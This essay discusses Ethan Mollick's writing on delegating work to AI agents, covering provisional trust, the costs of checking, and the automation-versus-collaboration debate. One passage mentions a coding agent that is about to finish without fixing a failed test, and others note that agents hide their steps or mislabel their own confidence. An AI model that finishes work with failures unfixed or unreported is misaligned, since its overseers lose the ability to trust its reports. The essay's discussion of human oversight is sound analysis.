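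Mollick is also open about AI being software. Sakar and Nayak quote his explanation that when a chatbot seems self-aware, it is "playing a role that I subtly give it".

Reminding people that AI isn't human may not help much. The researchers told managers that ALEX-3 was a generative AI system, and their estimates imply that nearly all the managers in the affected group remembered afterwards that an AI had written the documents. Those managers still checked the documents less well. Wiles attributes this to their seeing the work as delegated and no longer their own, and a reminder doesn't change that.

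Researchers could test Mollick's advice directly by having people write a report with a chatbot whose answers contain planted errors. They could tell some participants to think of it as a coworker and others as a tool, and tell half of each group that they alone will have to defend the report. If Wiles is right about responsibility, that last instruction should affect how much people check more than the choice between "coworker" and "tool" does.

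## Does the advice still hold when AI works alone or outperforms its user?

Mollick thinks his original advice now covers less of what people do with AI. In September 2025, he wrote in *On Working with Wizards* that co-intelligence was still important, but that users were moving "from partners to audience". *Co-Intelligence* assumes that someone reads each answer, corrects it and asks again. An agent may work for hours and return only the finished product, leaving the user to decide whether to trust it.

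### An error nobody had noticed

Mollick's best example is his job market paper, his first major work as an academic. He had spent more than a year writing it, and it had passed peer review at a major journal. He gave it to OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and told the model to "critique the methods of this paper, figure out better methods and apply them".

Nine minutes and 40 seconds later he had a detailed critique. According to the critique, GPT-5 Pro had written code to test his results, including Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs to see how much the answer varies. The critique upheld his main claim but identified a small error involving numbers in two tables. The paper didn't explain how the tables were connected, and nobody had spotted the error before.

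Mollick confirmed that the error was real, but he couldn't tell how the model had found it or whether it had done the other things it described. He could have repeated the whole analysis himself, but then he would have been doing the work he had delegated.

The finding Mollick confirmed is some reason to believe the rest of the critique, though not a strong one, because he could confirm it by comparing two sets of numbers, while deciding whether one statistical method is better than another takes judgement. He also knew the paper better than anyone. A student who asked for the same critique of a stranger's paper might not have been able to confirm even the error in the tables.

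In the same post, he had Claude turn a spreadsheet exercise about a desk manufacturer into one about a cheese shop. He found no substantive errors, though he would have assumed fewer business days a year. He had used the exercise in his own classes, so again he knew what to look for.

### Why delegation is hard to oversee

Agents can now take on far more than a critique or a spreadsheet. Mollick (2026), in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of how much human work an AI can do from a single prompt with at least a 50% chance of success. The estimate rose from four minutes in 2024 to 17 hours by April 2026, after which METR said its methods could no longer measure it accurately. At that limit, a user might get back two days' work with an even chance that it had failed, and would have to check whether it had.

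In June 2026 Mollick asked Claude Fable, a new Anthropic model, for an interactive map of how far people can travel from various cities in a given time. The model worked for hours, launching other AIs to collect more than 2,200 flights, rail schedules and road speeds. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, Mollick (2026) says it made hundreds of small judgement calls that he had no chance to weigh in on, and he calls the result "the ultimate black box".

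He did notice that the travel times to remote places like Greenland were only estimates, and told the model to find real ones. That problem was visible on the map. If the model had allowed too little time for getting from airports to city centres, every journey would have looked slightly too short, and he probably wouldn't have noticed.

A commenter on the wizard essay objected that opacity is a design choice. The commenter watches the steps in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and often interrupts, for example when it is about to finish without fixing a failed test. That works for short jobs. But Mollick, who said in October that "you can only be in so many loops at once", thought the record of the map project would be too long to be worth following.

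Christian Catalini, a researcher at MIT, makes a similar argument about the whole economy. According to MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?*, he argues that AI can produce complex work at almost no cost, while biology fixes the time a person needs to check it. MIT Sloan reports that AI systems are producing more software code than any individual can realistically audit, and that the code often ships anyway.

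Extra time wouldn't help someone who can't judge the work. Mollick (2026), in *The Overhang*, lists four advantages that people should bring to AI: deep knowledge, wide knowledge, taste and agency. He argues that only experts can see the pattern of where AI fails in their field. But he had already warned in the wizard essay that people lose a chance to build expertise each time they hand over a task. Catalini worries that companies that automate entry-level work will run short of future experts for the same reason. This is the novice problem at work instead of at school. The people who can delegate most safely may be those who learned their field before they could hand its tasks to AI.

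### The conjurer

In "Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence", his June 2026 post on One Useful Thing, Mollick wrote that his first book was about a world of chatbots, with people at the centre and AI helping them. He didn't think the book was exactly out of date, but AI companies had always wanted to build self-directing agents, and by his account the first real coding agents arrived in late 2025. He now had different questions, such as when to refuse AI's help and when to hand over a task entirely.

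*Co-Existence* therefore adds the conjurer to the centaur and the cyborg. Mollick made the charts for his launch-day post as a conjurer. He gave an agent a couple of sentences of suggestions, had it make many versions, picked some and told it to "make it better". The agent also corrected his arithmetic, because 30 months had passed between the two books, not the 28 he had planned to write. He calls conjuring the most powerful way to use AI, but warns that users lose control over how the AI gets its results.

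Mollick drafted every chapter of the book himself and used AI for feedback, checking facts and getting unstuck. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, quotes him as saying that AI found errors even in the sources he was citing. For the book's website, he instead gave Claude Code a few instructions and then suggested changes.

Mollick drafted the chapters himself partly because AI is still bad at long-form writing, and partly because readers want to know what he thinks and he wanted to tell them in his own voice. The second reason would still apply if AI wrote better than he does. So some of the advice to stay in charge holds even when AI outperforms its user, though it no longer has much to do with catching mistakes.

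According to Penguin's page for *Co-Existence* (2026), the book argues that AI's uneven abilities leave room for people, because AI would replace them if it were better at everything and would be of little use if it were worse at everything. On the book's website (2026), Mollick says AI is still unreliable at some easy things, such as counting the objects in a picture and knowing when to say "I don't know". The second weakness is especially awkward for a conjurer, who needs to know which parts of the work are doubtful.

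AI sometimes marks which parts of its work are uncertain. When Mollick had a Claude model reconstruct the writer Umberto Eco's library in 3D, it labelled every book as certain, a guess or unknown. Asking for such labels takes little effort and makes delegated work easier to check, although a model will get some labels wrong if its confidence is misplaced.

Early responses to *Co-Existence* have been friendly. Penguin's UK page quotes Clara Murray of the Financial Times, who calls the book "practical and funny", though publishers choose the most favourable quotes. John Warner (2026), who writes about reading and writing, stressed common ground in *Agreement on the Essential Human Capacities in the Age of AI*, saying that he and Mollick "both know what humans need".

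In his June post about Fable, Mollick writes that he is no longer sure he is even the wizard, and feels closer to a "patron" who describes what he wants, pays for it and judges it. The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2026) quotes this passage under the title *The declining potential for agency with LLMs*.

### Does provisional trust make AI an authority again?

Mollick's answer to the wizard problem is "provisional trust". He thinks perfect verification is becoming impossible, so people should ask whether a result is useful enough for their purpose instead of whether it is completely correct.

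This looks a lot like deference. Mollick writes that it is sometimes best to summon a wizard and just trust the result. He describes asking GPT-5 Pro factual questions and getting "the right answer. I think." Someone who accepts an analysis she can't follow has no reasons of her own for its conclusions, which was Lange's objection to opaque verdicts. Asking whether the analysis is useful doesn't avoid the problem. A sales forecast is useful for deciding whether to open a shop only if it is reasonably accurate, so she still needs some idea of how likely it is to be right.

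In Mollick's defence, accountants and builders routinely do work that their clients can't retrace, and the clients remain in charge. A patron chooses the task and can reject the result. She can also trust an AI with spreadsheets but not contracts, and withdraw that trust if it does badly. Lange's own rule allows a user to defer to a system that has proved reliable in a particular domain.

The defence works only if she would find out when the AI did badly. Mollick acknowledges that a driver whose GPS fails soon reaches a dead end, but a user may never discover that an analysis is wrong, and that better AI makes mistakes harder to spot. He hadn't found an error in GPT-5 Pro's answers, but admitted there might still be some. Even if he had thoroughly checked 20 answers chosen at random and found them all correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

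To keep her trust provisional, a user would have to continue checking at least a sample of the AI's work. If she never checks, she is treating the AI as an authority, even if she calls it a collaborator, and may be close to what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender.

### What a mistake would cost

How much to check depends on both the likelihood and the cost of an error. Suppose an agent's work contains a serious error 5% of the time. The charity director who applied for the reading-club grant can check a piece of work in an hour, which she values at $40, and she catches 80% of the errors. The last column includes the $40 for her hour.

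| Task | Cost of an error | Expected cost if she doesn't check | Expected cost if she checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest of newsletters | $50 | $2.50 | $40.50 |
| Budget for a grant | $5,000 | $250 | $90 |
| Lease on a building | $200,000 | $10,000 | $2,040 |

The agent is equally reliable in every row, but she should accept the digest as it is and check the budget and the lease, because checking pays for itself only when an error would cost more than $1,000.

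Even when the lease is important, she may do better to delegate the work and check it than to do it herself. Suppose she would need ten hours to do it and would make a serious error 2% of the time. Her expected cost would be $4,400, which is more than the cost of delegating and checking. High stakes favour the method that leaves the fewest errors, which may not be the one where people do the most work.

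But if she catches only 20% of the agent's errors because its steps are hidden, the expected cost of delegating the lease rises to $8,040, and she should do it herself or pay a lawyer. The hidden steps hardly matter for the digest, because she wasn't going to check it anyway. In practice nobody can tell her the error rate, so she would have to estimate it from the work she does check.

Mollick made a similar distinction in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026), where he describes telling the model to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and proposed a service to tell equipment sales reps which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have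 been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan.

Mollick refused the model permission to start sending records requests to local governments and had it make a demo instead. He worried that the business would take customers' money and give them nothing of quality in return, whereas a flawed plan would have wasted only a little of his own time. His question about whether a result is useful enough for its purpose leaves out the people a mistake would harm, though he clearly considered them in this case.

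He also wrote that AI's weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations. When he asked Fable to recreate a famously hard literature course taught by the poet W. H. Auden, he found no major errors in the result. But the first version was joyless, and its confident readings of poems didn't draw on what Auden had said about them. A fact-check wouldn't have caught these problems. The model fixed them within minutes, but only after he pointed them out.

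Readers also have to take some of this on trust. The education writer Stephen Downes found the demonstration convincing, but he could not afford more than a few minutes with Fable. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Downes (2026) says he is assuming that Mollick is honest, which he thinks is fair.

### The case for building collaborators instead

David Autor, an economist at MIT, and James Manyika, an executive at Google, would rather change the tools than teach people to live with wizards. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025), written a few weeks before the wizard essay and not about Mollick, argues that wherever AI can't yet do a whole job reliably, companies should build it to work with experts instead of replacing them.

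An automation tool, such as an automatic transmission, does its job without oversight. A collaboration tool, such as a stethoscope, extends what an expert can do and is no help to anyone else. Autor and Manyika say AI can be either, but not both on the same task. An automation tool has to be nearly flawless to be useful, whereas a stethoscope can help a doctor even if it is far from infallible.

They think automation that almost works is worse than a good collaboration tool, because someone still has to step in when it fails, and that person is out of practice. Their example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off, as designed. The startled pilots had little recent experience of flying by hand, and they faced at least 19 warning and caution messages. The plane could still fly, but the pilots put it into a stall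 and didn't recover.

By contrast, a head-up display shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight while the pilot keeps flying. Autor and Manyika report that damaged tails and burst tyres are less common when pilots land with these displays than when they use automatic landing systems.

They also blame design for the radiology result that Moehring described, in which access to a good AI didn't make radiologists more accurate on average. The AI gave a verdict that the radiologist could accept or reject. Two doctors who disagreed could have discussed why, and might have reached a third diagnosis.

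This is a serious objection to conjuring because a conjurer, like the pilots, takes no part in the machine's work but is responsible when it goes wrong. In Autor and Manyika's terms, if a user has to check every result to prevent a disaster, the automation has failed to provide the promised benefit.

But they accept that fading skills do little harm if a failure doesn't create an emergency. If the charity director finds a mistake in her budget, she can fix it the next day, although she could still lose the ability to spot it. They also say that collaboration isn't better in itself, since nobody wants to operate an office lift by hand.

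Their argument depends on how long AI stays unreliable. In August 2025 they thought it probably wouldn't be ready for full automation in a meaningful sense "for most of the next decade". That forecast already looks too cautious for many computer tasks. It has held up better for whole jobs, and Mollick wasn't willing to let Fable run a small business. Medicine may be a hard case for them. In *Ethan Mollick on AI*, Topol and Mollick (2026) discussed whether AI might do better than doctors who use it.

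Mollick agrees with Autor and Manyika about policy. He told Mills that governments should encourage companies to use AI for augmentation rather than automation, and that most chief executives he talks to don't want pure automation either. They disagree less than they seem to, because Autor and Manyika are mostly concerned with what companies should build, while Mollick also advises people on using what companies already sell. A user can't redesign an agent, but she can have it stop for approval before each major step, which makes it a little more like a collaborator.

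### Where one educator draws the line

In *Mollik’s centaurs, cyborgs and conjurers (with a 4th c added)*, Lydia Arnold (2026), an educator who praises *Co-Existence*, sorts 17 of her own tasks into Mollick's three modes. She works as a centaur when she decides what an assessment is for and has AI look for barriers to accessibility. She works as a cyborg when she develops a research argument by moving between the data, the theory and a chatbot that tests her reasoning.

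She finds cyborg work the hardest to describe, because she gets so immersed that she can't easily see which parts were hers. She expects students to have the same trouble when they declare how they used AI. Her post was partly an example, since she dictated her ideas and had the AI service Perplexity create the list of tasks. The list needed a good number of corrections, some because Perplexity had mixed up Mollick's terms, and she could make them because she had read the book.

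Arnold won't delegate reading qualitative data or the first round of coding, in which a researcher labels passages by theme. She might use AI to refine the codes once she knows the material. She thinks she has to immerse herself in the data to understand it, and that this is also part of handling it ethically. She doesn't argue that AI would do the first round badly, so her reasons would still apply if it became better at coding than she is. Doing this work herself also leaves her able to judge what the AI suggests later.

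As a conjurer, Arnold has AI turn the week's circulars into a short audio briefing and update an annual paper that she calls "largely performative". Mistakes in these would probably do little harm. A mistake by the agent that tracks students through admissions could do more. It identifies who needs a letter and what information is missing, and she acts on the cases it flags. If it overlooked a student, she couldn't tell from her list, and the student might wait weeks for a letter. She could reduce that risk by checking a few unflagged students each week.
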